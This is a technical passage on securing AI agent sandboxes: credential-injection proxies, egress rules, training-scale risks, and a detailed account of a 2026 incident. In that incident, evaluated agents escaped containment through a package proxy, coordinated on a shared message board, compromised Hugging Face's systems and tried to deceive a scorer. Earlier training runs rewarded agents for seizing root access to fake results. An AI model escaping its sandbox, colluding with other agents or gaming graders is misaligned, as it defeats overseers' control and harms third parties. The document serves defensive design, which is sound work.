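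Acme should also use a GitHub token that can only read acme/router, so that a mistake in the proxy's rules would expose much less. The proxy's rules matter more for services that issue only keys with full account access.

If the agent's task is to repair an old bug in acme/router, the rules that stop the agent from seeing the published fix have to apply before the proxy adds any key.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a small test of this kind of injection with GitHub. A program in a sandbox requested the logged-in user's details without supplying a token, and GitHub returned them, so the proxy must have added the credential. The researchers then searched for the secret from inside the sandbox and found no credential in its 20 environment variables and none of the 12 credential files they checked for. All 16 of their probes gave the expected result.

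The test gives direct evidence that the credential was absent from the usual places, but it used a fixed set of checks rather than an agent that kept trying new methods. Hiding a key is also easier than preventing its misuse.

### What injection leaves exposed

The agent can still misuse any action the proxy permits. For example, an agent allowed to send text to a model provider can include private files in that text. CapSeal, by Jin and colleagues, limits such misuse by checking the body of a request as well as its destination. Each permission can specify which fields a request may contain and how large it may be. This can prevent an agent from deleting a file when it only has permission to ask a question. But checking a request's structure cannot determine whether the text in a valid field is confidential.

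A service may also return the secret. An error message might repeat the request's headers, which would give the sandbox the key that the proxy had just added. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a partial defense for secrets that customers define themselves. The proxy searches each reply for the secret, including several common encodings of it, and masks any match. It also refuses partial replies and compressed formats it cannot read, because it could not search them properly. Docker warns that this cannot guarantee secrecy, since a service could split the secret across separate fields. OpenShell does not change replies.

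A proxy cannot mask a credential it has never seen. For example, when a client asks GitHub for an archive of a private repository, GitHub replies with a temporary link that gives access to the file without the original token. Other services have operations that create long-lived keys. A proxy should block those operations unless the task needs them.

Some traffic cannot go through these proxies. Infisical's Agent Proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS, which excludes SSH, the protocol that administrators use to run commands on other machines. Docker handles SSH separately by keeping the private key on the host and letting programs in the sandbox request signatures from the host. The agent cannot copy the key, but it can use it to authenticate to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules let it reach.

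Jin and colleagues reject this arrangement because limits on how an agent uses the signatures are hard to enforce. In CapSeal, the broker itself connects to the remote machine and runs a command that matches an approved template. It also checks the machine's identity against a stored key, so an attacker cannot redirect the connection. Infisical has a similar service for databases. The agent connects to a local port without a password, and the service supplies the credential to the database.

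A credential proxy does not necessarily control egress either. Infisical's proxy relies on environment variables to direct traffic to it, and by default it forwards requests for unknown hosts unchanged. Some programs can also bypass Hermes's proxy, and Nous Research advises operators who depend on it for isolation not to run untrusted code that opens its own connections. Cloudflare and LangSmith intercept traffic in the sandbox's network, so their products work whether or not a program is set up to use a proxy.

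### Every key in one place

Moving keys from many sandboxes to one proxy makes the proxy a more valuable target. One example is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that was attacked in March 2026. It lets programs call many model providers through one service, so it often holds keys for all of them.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), someone bypassed the project's release process and published two malicious versions of its Python package on March 24. The added code collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent them to a server that did not belong to the project. LiteLLM suspected that the attack began with credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner the project used in its build process. The malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but the project told anyone who had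 installed or upgraded the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

The incident supports the concern about concentrating keys in one place. Credential injection offers no protection when malicious code runs in the gateway itself, because the gateway needs the real keys to work. However, LiteLLM's notice gives no count of the stolen keys, so it can't be used to tell how much this concentration worsened the theft. The code also ran on developers' own machines and in automated builds, where it could steal any keys it found.

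Injection would have helped if an agent had installed the malicious package in its sandbox, perhaps as a dependency of another library. The code would have found placeholders that were useless outside the sandbox, instead of the real keys that ordinary environment variables would have held. Default deny would probably also have stopped the code from sending anything to the attacker's server, since an operator would have had no reason to allow that server.

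The same measure can protect the proxy. Infisical's Agent Proxy needs to contact only Infisical's server and the services that its customers have defined, so a firewall could block everything else. This works only if the agents do not also use the proxy for general browsing. Pinning dependencies to specific versions also helps. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image escaped the attack because the image pinned its dependencies and did not install the malicious packages.

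Operators can also reduce the number of keys that one break-in exposes. Hermes starts its proxy with only the keys it needs, according to Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals*. A large organization could run a separate proxy for each project. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage, unless an attacker also steals the long-lived secret that the proxy uses to renew them. Keeping the proxy small helps too, because every library in it could give an attacker a way to reach the keys.

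### From deployed agents to training

Training increases both the number of sandboxes and the number of attempts to misuse them. If each of the 26,000 sandboxes in an average Amazon run had an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of leaking a shared key, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^26,000 ≈ 93%.

Real rollouts are not independent, because the same model produces them and training can reinforce a forbidden use of the key. Loganathan makes the same argument about scale for fleets of deployed agents, where every log line, package installation and file is another place where a key can leak.

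Keys can also leak through training. Developers save the text of rollouts, including any key that appears in a command's output. Trainers commonly exclude tool output from the text that the model learns to produce. But if the model copies the key into its next command, the key becomes part of the model's own text, and an update could make the model more likely to repeat it. A placeholder would reveal nothing useful in either case.

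Thousands of rollouts may share one account at an outside service, in which case only the proxy can identify which rollout sent a request. The identity it checks should therefore belong to a single rollout. If a system reuses a sandbox for several rollouts, it should issue a new identity for each one. Otherwise, an investigator could not tell which rollout had misused the key.

Sharing an account can also distort rewards. If a service permits 5,000 requests an hour and 1,000 rollouts share the account, each rollout can make five requests an hour on average. If a few agents send hundreds each, the service will start refusing requests from the others, and correct attempts will fail for the same reason as in DeepSeek's mirror outages. A proxy that identifies each rollout can give each one its own limit. The trainer can then treat a rollout that exceeded its own limit differently from one that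 failed because the shared account reached its limit.

Rollouts could pass answers to one another through a shared account. An agent that can write to a repository might save a solution there for another attempt at the same task to read. A read-only key would prevent this. For many training tasks, a simulated service with no real account behind it would be safer still.

Some proxies designed for deployed agents may not handle training loads well. Infisical's Agent Proxy looks up an agent's permissions on its first request and then refreshes them every 60 seconds. With 6,000 active rollouts, that would mean about 100 refreshes a second, and short rollouts would gain little from the cached permissions. If an operator withdraws an agent's permission, the proxy may keep using the key until the next refresh. A longer interval reduces the load but extends this delay.

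A leaked key is easier to replace in some systems than in others. In Anthropic's system, running sessions use the new key on their next call. With OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, the developer has to start a new session, and deleting the stored copy of the key does not cancel the original at the outside service. A training team would need to revoke the key there and decide what to do with any rollouts still in progress.

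The speed of these proxies under a training load is largely unmeasured. Cloudflare says its proxy adds extremely little latency because the handler runs on the same machine, but gives no figure. A useful test would run the same tasks with and without the proxy, as Jin and colleagues propose for CapSeal, while thousands of sandboxes start at once. It should also give capable agents a reason to misuse the key, then count how often they succeed using requests the proxy allows.

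## Agents and tools outside the cluster: LEGO-RL and customer-hosted tools

If the harness runs inside the sandbox, the operator can block every outbound connection except the one to the model, because the harness has to send each prompt to the GPU servers. The agent has a shell in the same sandbox and can usually use that connection too. Amazon instead runs the agent loop outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so its sandboxes never have to contact the model.

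Developers accept this exposure to train a model in the harness customers will use. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training Cursor's model in the same harness as the deployed version, with equivalent tools. Gains made in one harness may not carry over to another. Du and colleagues tested KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model whose developers report its results with Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 3.4 points above the model it was built from when both used Claude Code, but 0.4 points below when both used OpenHands, another harness. The researchers could not isolate the cause.

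### A model call in LEGO-RL

LEGO-RL, Huawei's training framework, runs Claude Code, OpenHands or OpenCode unmodified in a fresh sandbox for each rollout. A small adapter starts the harness and connects it to a proxy that accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, alongside the software that generates text. A model call takes this route:

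1. The harness assembles a prompt from the task, the conversation and the latest tool results, and sends it to the proxy as an ordinary API request.
2. The proxy passes the request to an inference server, which runs a copy of the model. Later calls from the same rollout go to the same server.
3. As the server generates the reply, the proxy records the identifier and probability of each token. It also records a mask, which marks the tokens that the model produced.
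4. The harness receives the reply as ordinary text and tool calls, and runs the tools in the sandbox.
5. When the rollout ends, the record and the reward go to the trainer, which updates the weights and sends them to the inference servers.

The harness needs no training code, and the agent cannot rewrite the record by changing files in its sandbox.

### Why the trainer needs the original tokens

It might seem simpler to save the conversation as text and convert it back into tokens later. But the trainer has to compare two probabilities for each token the model produced:

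*ω* = *p*(token | context) in the trainer / *p*(token | context) when the model generated it.

If the weights have not changed, *ω* should be close to 1. As training changes them, the ratio corrects for the rollout having come from a slightly older model.

The same text can correspond to several token sequences. For example, a model might write "router" as two tokens, "rout" and "er", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.4 for the pair. When the trainer converts the saved text back to tokens, it may get the single token "router", to which the model had given a probability of 0.1. The trainer would then reward or penalize a token the model never produced. It would also divide 0.1 by 0.4 and get a ratio of 0.25, although the model's weights were the same. Errors that raise the ratio can remove valid data, because Liu and colleagues give no weight to tokens with a ratio above 2.

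Harnesses make this worse by rewriting the conversation between calls. They summarize long histories, drop old messages, and change the spacing or order of a tool call's arguments. These edits change the tokens, even when they preserve the meaning. LEGO-RL's proxy therefore compares each new prompt with its own record, message by message. Prompts and tool results must match exactly, while tool calls only need the same identifier and function name. In rollouts with Claude Code, this rule resolved 207 of 222 apparent mismatches. If the proxy cannot match part of the history reliably, LEGO-RL leaves that part out of training.

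The mask keeps the model from learning to produce text that came from files, commands or websites, including any instructions an attacker planted there.

For some models, the trainer can have the exact tokens and still compute different probabilities from those computed during generation. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts, and small numerical differences can change which experts it uses. LEGO-RL records which experts the model used during generation and uses the same ones in the trainer. In one test, this raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from 0.9946 to 0.9993.

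Checking the original tokens also catches mistakes that can disappear when a tool call is parsed. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed tool calls and ran them through four public training frameworks. Three of the frameworks still executed between 8 and 10 of them. One malformed call gave the same parameter twice, and the parsers for that format kept the second value, so the command that ran was one that deletes a directory instead of one that lists files. A check on the parsed calls let 6 of the 13 through, but a check on the original tokens rejected them all. Any proxy that approves commands should therefore check the version that will run.

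### What the model connection exposes

General Reasoning's system for Avalon-M1 also keeps the tokens on the server, and the harness needs only an HTTP client. According to Zarov and colleagues, each request must include two headers. One contains a rollout identifier, which groups all calls by a team of agents into one training sample. The other identifies the agent, so the server can keep each agent's turns separate. The server returns an identifier for each reply, which the harness uses to report the reward.

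These identifiers organize the record, but they do not prove who sent a request. If an agent could contact the server directly and choose its own headers, it might add calls to another rollout's record. Training would then apply that rollout's reward to those calls. Access to the reward reports would be more serious, since an agent could falsely report a failure as a success.

Arctic-SWE's network rules permit two routes, one of which is a tunnel from each sandbox to the trainer. Its software builds on Prime-RL, a training framework from Prime Intellect. In Prime Intellect's general design, an interception server receives the harness's model requests over a local connection or a tunnel, then forwards them to the model's actual API. A tunnel may dangerously give a sandbox access to more than the model. For example, inference servers also accept new weights from the trainer, and no sandbox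 should be able to use that function.

The last column of this table lists the protections that each exposure calls for, whether or not the system already has them:

| System | Connection to the model | Main exposure | Authentication and quotas needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO-RL (Du and colleagues) | API request from the sandbox to the proxy | The agent makes extra model calls or adds them to its own record | A token for each rollout that expires when it ends; limits on tokens and simultaneous calls |
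| Avalon-M1 (Zarov and colleagues) | HTTP request with rollout and agent identifiers | Calls recorded under another rollout; false reward reports | Identifiers that the server checks against a token; a separate credential for rewards; limits for each agent and team |
| Arctic-SWE (Liu and colleagues) | Tunnel from the sandbox to the trainer | Other services at the trainer's end | A tunnel restricted to model calls; a token and limits for each rollout |

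The proxy cannot use an access token in the sandbox to tell the harness from the agent, because an agent with root can read whatever the harness reads. The token can only tie calls to one rollout, so the proxy has to enforce limits on turns and tokens itself. Arctic-SWE allows 100 turns and 131,072 tokens per rollout, with at most 32,768 tokens in a reply. If only the harness counted turns and tokens, an agent could exceed these limits by calling the model directly.

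Limits on simultaneous calls also keep the load even. Arctic-SWE originally sent all of a rollout's calls to one inference server, as LEGO-RL does, so that the server could reuse its earlier work on the conversation. At one point, a single server had 186 requests while the others had 8. Snowflake's engineers then assigned each group of rollouts to the least busy server and capped the number on each. The time per training update fell from 22 to 11.6 minutes.

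Recording the tokens inside the sandbox is riskier. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a proxy that runs in the sandbox with OpenCode and forwards its model calls. The defaults limit each reply to 4,096 tokens and OpenCode's run to 600 seconds. This setup is convenient, but an agent with root could change the record or bypass the token limit, so the model server should keep its own record and limit.

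The connection may also lead outside the cluster, because the interception server can forward requests to a commercial provider during an evaluation. Some providers' APIs offer web search as an option, and a request that turns it on would give the agent search results even if the sandbox's own traffic is completely blocked. The proxy can prevent this by removing the option from requests unless the task allows web search.

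### Tools on a customer's servers

The connection can also run in the opposite direction, when a model in training needs tools that belong to somebody else. OpenAI offered this to some customers as agent reinforcement fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model for the customer's tasks. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference organizer, OpenAI's staff explained that the model calls the customer's tools at addresses on the public internet. After each rollout, OpenAI's system gets the reward by calling another of the customer's addresses. The tools that Will Hang of OpenAI described include terminals, document search and internal customer support systems (InfoQ, 2025).

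The customer's servers are exposed to a model that is still learning to use them. A training run sends thousands of requests, including many that make no sense, to a company that may be used to a few careful ones from its own staff. The customer needs to verify that each request comes from the training provider. It also needs to determine which rollout the request belongs to, or one rollout could change a file or record that another is using. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, gave each rollout its own virtual machine to prevent such interference, according to ZenML's *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Production AI Agents*.

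The reward service needs stronger protection than the tools. If it runs on the same machine as a terminal the model can use, the model might read the grading code or the reference answers. The customer should also keep real personal data out of the tools, because the provider receives every reply and private details can leak through training just as keys can.

OpenAI is closing the service this arrangement depends on. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as the only supported model and states that the platform no longer accepts new users. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the restriction to May 7, 2026. A developer's post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice that active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.

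Other providers offer parts of the same arrangement. Microsoft has a private preview in which its training service calls a customer's address to get the reward. Fireworks AI has removed its managed service, and customers now write the program that runs the rollouts and connect it to a training API. This program can call the tools from inside the customer's network, so the tools need no public address. The customer then takes over controlling the calls.

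### Rate limits under a training load

Suppose a training step uses 64 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task and 20 tool calls per rollout. The total is

64 × 16 × 20 = 20,480 calls.

If the service accepts 100 calls a second, handling all 20,480 calls takes at least 205 seconds. If the proxy can answer 60% of them from a cache of earlier replies, only 8,192 reach the service, and the minimum falls to about 82 seconds.

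Whether the limit delays training depends on how the calls are spread over time. In Du and colleagues' measurements, the agent's part of a rollout lasted 840 seconds on average. If 20,480 calls were spread evenly over that time, there would be only about 24 a second. But if all 1,024 rollouts start together and immediately make a call, the last reply takes more than ten seconds. A client with a ten-second timeout would drop about 24 of those calls, even though the service and the agents are working correctly.

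A proxy can hold excess calls in a queue and take them from each rollout in turn, so one busy agent does not delay all the others. The waiting time should not count against the agent. Zarov and colleagues set deadlines using derived latency, an estimate of how long the same work would take on a fixed reference system, so a rollout does not lose time when other jobs are using the cluster.

LEGO-RL excludes rollouts that time out or fail during setup from training, which removed 2.4% of rollouts with OpenHands, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code. Arctic-SWE keeps rollouts that exceed the time limit and gives unfinished tasks a score of zero. Excluding every timeout doesn't penalize agents for wasting time, but scoring every timeout as a failure penalizes them for slow services. The proxy's log can help distinguish timeouts caused by the agent from those caused by a service, because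 it records how long each call waited and whether the service replied.

### Retries and repeated actions

Even rare failures affect many rollouts. If 1% of calls fail at random, about 18% of rollouts with 20 calls will have at least one failure. Retrying each failed call once reduces this to about 0.2%. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it does not apply to an outage, when retries add load to a failing service. A proxy should therefore limit retries and wait longer before each successive one.

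Retrying is safe for a search but not for every action. Suppose an agent sends a refund request to a payment service. The service refunds the customer, but its reply gets lost. If the proxy sends the request again, the customer receives the money twice.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique identifier for one intended action. The client includes the same key in every retry. The service stores the result and, if the key arrives again, returns it without repeating the action. The key must identify the action rather than its contents, since an agent may have good reason to make two refunds of the same amount. It must also cover only automatic retries, so if the model receives an error and tries again, the proxy will treat this as a new action. The error message should say when the outcome is unknown so that the agent can check before repeating the request.

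Repeated requests can also affect the reward. Zarov and colleagues found that some environments graded an answer again when an agent resubmitted it after the task had ended. They added a control that accepts only one final result per session, and 48 environments adopted it. In 24 environments, they also fixed problems caused by agents using the same files, counters or graders at once.

An alternative is to restart the whole rollout in a new sandbox. In one Arctic-SWE run, the system recorded 378 failed attempts from sandbox and connection errors, but only 174 of 138,624 rollouts (0.13%) ended in an error. In another experiment, the rate was 7.69%. Restarting works well if everything the agent changed was inside the old sandbox, but it does not undo a refund or a message sent to a customer's server.

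### Cached, recorded and simulated replies

Caching works well in this kind of training because the rollouts in a group attempt the same task and often begin with the same calls. If 16 agents make the same search, the service may need to answer only once. But if all 16 requests arrive before the first reply, a simple cache will forward them all. The proxy can avoid this by sending the first request and holding the others until the reply arrives.

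Rewards can come from a cache too. The open-source training framework rLLM includes a financial agent. Another language model grades the agent's answers, and a gateway caches the rewards. Caching saves money and gives identical answers the same score, but it also repeats any grading mistake.

The main danger of caching is an outdated reply. Suppose an agent reads a support ticket, closes it and reads it again to check. If the proxy returns the first reply from its cache, the ticket still appears open. The agent may close it again or conclude that the tool is broken, and the model learns from an error the cache caused. To prevent this, the proxy can give each rollout its own cache for data agents can change, and delete the relevant entries after every change. Rollouts can share cached replies only if the data stays the same and every rollout has permission to read it.

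Data can also change without any action by the agent. A cached price or document may be out of date by the next training step, while the grader uses the current version. An expiry time limits the problem, but some rollouts in a group may still receive the old reply and others the new one. It is safer to use one fixed version of the data for the whole group and for grading. The proxy should not cache temporary errors, because one brief failure could then affect all 16 rollouts.

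Some tasks call for a recorded reply instead of a live one. In forecasting and trading tasks, Zarov and colleagues treat any data from after the agent's first decision as a leak. A live search might reveal the outcome the agent is supposed to predict, but a recorded reply from the correct date would not.

Recorded replies also avoid rate limits and real side effects, but they cover only requests made earlier. When an agent searches for something new, it is better for the proxy to return an explicit error than the closest match, which may be a plausible answer to a different question. Recording suits fixed document collections better than services where each action changes what happens next.

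A simulated service can handle those actions. Each rollout gets its own copy, where an agent can close tickets or issue refunds without affecting anyone. The simulation must behave enough like the real service for the agent's skills to transfer, and agents may learn to exploit any flaw in it. Keeping such environments reliable takes ongoing work. General Reasoning merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during its training run.

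## When the package proxy became the way out: OpenAI, 2026

Every design described so far depends on the proxy being secure against the agents that use it. OpenAI tested agents in sandboxes that had no internet access of their own, and provided an internal package proxy so that the agents could install software. In July 2026, agents under test found flaws in the proxy, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

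### The design before the incident

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes an isolated container for each run, with network access that staff configured separately from it. The isolation was meant to keep a model's code away from the public internet and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Tasks got what they needed from outside through two internal services. Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, was the package proxy. OpenAI used it to keep sandboxes from contacting public registries directly and to make installs more reliable. WebCache, available only to some workloads, provided web content under central rules. OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, keep agents away from prohibited sites and make each model's network activity traceable.

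In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment highly isolated and said its only network access was for installing packages through the proxy. This was accurate for the sandboxes, but the proxy, Artifactory, had internet access so that it could fetch packages.

The incident involved ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks that measures a model's hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at their best. It relied on another large piece of software to contain the agents while they tried to break into these programs.

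### May to July 2026

The behavior began in training, on ordinary office and research tasks. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory connect to the internet, failed, and left a file on the server in the process. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file stored a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

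Agents later used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and gain administrator access to the server. Their heavy use brought the server down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. An agent was on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

| Date | Component | Power that mattered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Artifactory's file storage | Storing files that other agents could read | A message board |
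| May 26 | Artifactory's fetching function | Sending requests to outside addresses that an agent chose | Internet access |
| June 26 | Artifactory's token service | Issuing administrator tokens | New administrator accounts; within days, commands running on the server |
| July 8 | The rebuilt Artifactory | Fetching from outside; creating directories without a login | Internet access and a new message board |
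| July 10–11 | Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the web | Uploading datasets for Hugging Face's servers to process | Access to production secrets, then commands running on production servers |
| July 11–13 | Credentials found on those servers | Managing clusters and reading private code | Administrator-level access to a cluster; four private code repositories downloaded |
| July 13 | Artifactory's handling of Ruby packages | Running code on the server | Theft of the key that signs Artifactory's administrator tokens |
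| July 19 | The machine hosting Artifactory | Root access, then control of the cluster | Access to OpenAI's internal secrets |

Agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker to administrator or host-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and the next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had stored outside. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

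An internal research model, trained to persist and to work with other agents, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, took part with reduced safeguards.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. These figures are estimates because the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their work focused on July 7 to 13. OpenAI's account is the only detailed one for most of what happened in May and June, and for the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

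### One credential for many workloads

Many research workloads used the same credential to log in to Artifactory. OpenAI could not tell from the credential which agent had made a request, and could not revoke it for one agent without revoking it for all of them. The credential also let agents store files, which installing a package does not require. They used this permission to start the first message board, without exploiting any flaw.

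A separate, short-lived token for each rollout, valid only for downloads, would have prevented that first message board. It would have reduced the risk of the June 26 attack only if it had also kept agents away from the token service, which had a flaw that let an agent with ordinary rights gain administrator rights.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, but the message board returned two days later. According to OpenAI's summary of the incident, the rebuilt server let users create directories without logging in, so agents without the credential still posted messages by writing them in the directory names.

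During the cleanup on July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

### Shared storage as a channel

Installing a package can change the package cache, even though it looks like a read-only operation. If an agent requests a package that the cache lacks, the server fetches it and stores a copy, which other agents may then be able to detect. METR notes that Artifactory does not isolate its users from one another. Agents could see traces of other agents' installs before anyone had left a message, and they learned from these traces that they were not alone. Creating the directories on the July message board required only the permissions that an install needs.

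A download-only token would therefore not have been enough. The server needed to keep rollouts separate, so that no agent could see what another had done there. An operator could give each rollout its own cache, but this would require more storage and repeated downloads. Alternatively, a separate process could fill a fixed, read-only collection of packages in advance, but agents would be limited to the libraries in it.

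Storage also carries information between runs. On July 19, agents based on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in parts of the cache open to anonymous readers. They used these to regain administrator access without repeating the original attack. If each run had started with clean storage, the later agents would not have found this material.

The rebuild in early July erased the old message board but not what the models had already learned, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the board and the internet route existed. OpenAI's review of past rollouts found that training had rewarded agents for improvising such channels, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to them during the evaluation.

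A shared cache can also spread malicious software. Starting on July 9, agents exploited another flaw to make Artifactory store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. An installer's hash check offers little protection if the same server supplies both the file and the hash. The operator can instead record the expected hash in advance, somewhere the package server cannot change it, and reject any file that does not match.

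### A route through a permitted service

On July 9, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to contact and which had its own internet access. This is transitive egress, traffic that leaves a closed environment through a permitted service.

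A server-side request forgery flaw made this possible by turning Artifactory into a confused deputy. This type of flaw lets a client make a server send requests to addresses the client chooses, using the server's network access.

Default deny should therefore have applied to Artifactory as well as to the sandboxes. The first outside page an agent reached on July 8 was a public bug tracker, and later agents used a web-testing service and a screenshot service as relays. A firewall that let Artifactory contact only package registries would have blocked connections to all three, even with the flaw in place.

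Such a list would have left some openings. Registries accept uploads as well as downloads, and the agents kept stolen credentials and attack files in an account on an artifact-hosting platform, which a package server may have good reason to contact. Splitting the job between two programs would be safer. One would fetch approved packages from the internet and copy them into a store, and the other would serve them to sandboxes without any outside connection. An agent that took over the second program would gain no route to the internet, although new packages would take longer to arrive.

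WebCache had a different weakness. It forwarded requests to change things on another site, even when they used somebody else's credentials. On May 26, agents in a training run used WebCache to find six Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed on the web. Through WebCache, they used tokens to create a repository and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's app-hosting service. The first request they sent through the relay was a Google search. OpenAI reports no software flaw in this case. A rule that allowed only reads and removed credentials supplied by the sandbox would have stopped the agents from creating the repository and setting up the relay. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode contributed to the July break-in.

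A permitted site that runs its users' programs can become a relay to sites the rules forbid. In July, agents used an application on Modal, a cloud computing company, as such a relay and as a base for the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. One of its customers had left a public entry point to the application unsecured.

### General-purpose software as a boundary

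Artifactory is built to manage a company's software, so it stores files, handles many package formats, manages users and runs plug-ins. An agent that installs a Python library needs very little of this. The flaws OpenAI describes were in several functions, including token renewal, fetching from outside, container-image storage and Ruby packages. Willison (2026) found that the release notes for one Artifactory update credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

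A product with this many functions is far from the small reference monitor that Anderson called for. Operators can hide most of the functions behind a small proxy that accepts only installers' download requests. After the July outage, OpenAI restricted the kinds of requests that agents could make and blocked the paths it knew were vulnerable, but agents found other flaws in the server within two days.

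JFrog's response to the incident, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), argues for repairing vulnerabilities quickly. Quick repairs help every customer, but they could not have contained these agents. OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog on July 6, and by July 8 the agents were using a different flaw that nobody had reported. If the model under test can find new vulnerabilities, it will have them before the vendor can patch them.

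The damage also depended on where Artifactory ran. On July 19, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from an Artifactory container to its host machine, then took control of the cluster. They read 956 entries in OpenAI's secrets store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They would have gained much less if Artifactory had run in its own virtual machine, on a dedicated cluster with no access to those secrets. Operators have to plan for the proxy itself being compromised, especially when it has as much code as Artifactory.

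### Alerts that did not stop the runs

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The evaluations resumed two days later, and on July 11 agents ran their first commands at Hugging Face.

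The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired the server as they would after an ordinary software compromise, and the models that had caused the incident went back to work on the same tasks.

These runs should have failed closed, meaning that a confirmed crossing of the boundary would stop the run automatically and nobody could restart it until staff understood how the agent had got through. Stopping at every suspicious request would be impractical, since agents often scan networks and try forbidden addresses, as DeepSeek's did. A developer could instead record failed attempts and stop only for successful ones. The June 27 findings would have met even that threshold.

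OpenAI has since adopted a rule close to this. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system, which uses other models to review agents' reasoning and actions. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a favorable test because OpenAI had already studied the attack to improve its monitors.

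### Impossible tasks, training and missing safeguards

ExploitGym gave many agents no legitimate way to succeed. Across many attempts, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

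METR also found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, where no attack on the specified vulnerability could work. A task that no model has solved may be very hard without being impossible. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason more.

Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. However, they had read in the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check their method, so they kept looking for a way to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI initially said they were searching for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

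OpenAI attributes part of the behavior to training. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their infrastructure more often as the run progressed. One task required a post on a test website to show a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gave itself root access, changed the time and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent broke into the environment that held a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied the program and was also rewarded. Each success made similar attempts more likely, so the broken tasks and weak boundaries did lasting harm.

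The evaluations also lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customers get, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky commands. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't remove the need for a strong boundary. Developers sometimes have to switch safeguards off, because a test that blocks hacking requests cannot measure how well a model hacks. Even a hundredfold reduction, applied evenly to the 700 or so agents in the attack, would leave about seven, and one agent was enough to start the message board. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but this did not stop the rest.

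### The redesign

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required all sandboxes in the research environment to run in small virtual machines. It initially denied the sandboxes all outbound access and later removed Artifactory from the environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, adds that the company removed other shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the permanent privileges of the rest.

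The August technical report sets out the longer-term design. High-risk and untrusted workloads are allowed neither direct nor transitive internet access. When a task needs web material, they can use a service that supplies stored copies. Other research workloads can use the service to fetch live pages, but only after OpenAI approves each case.

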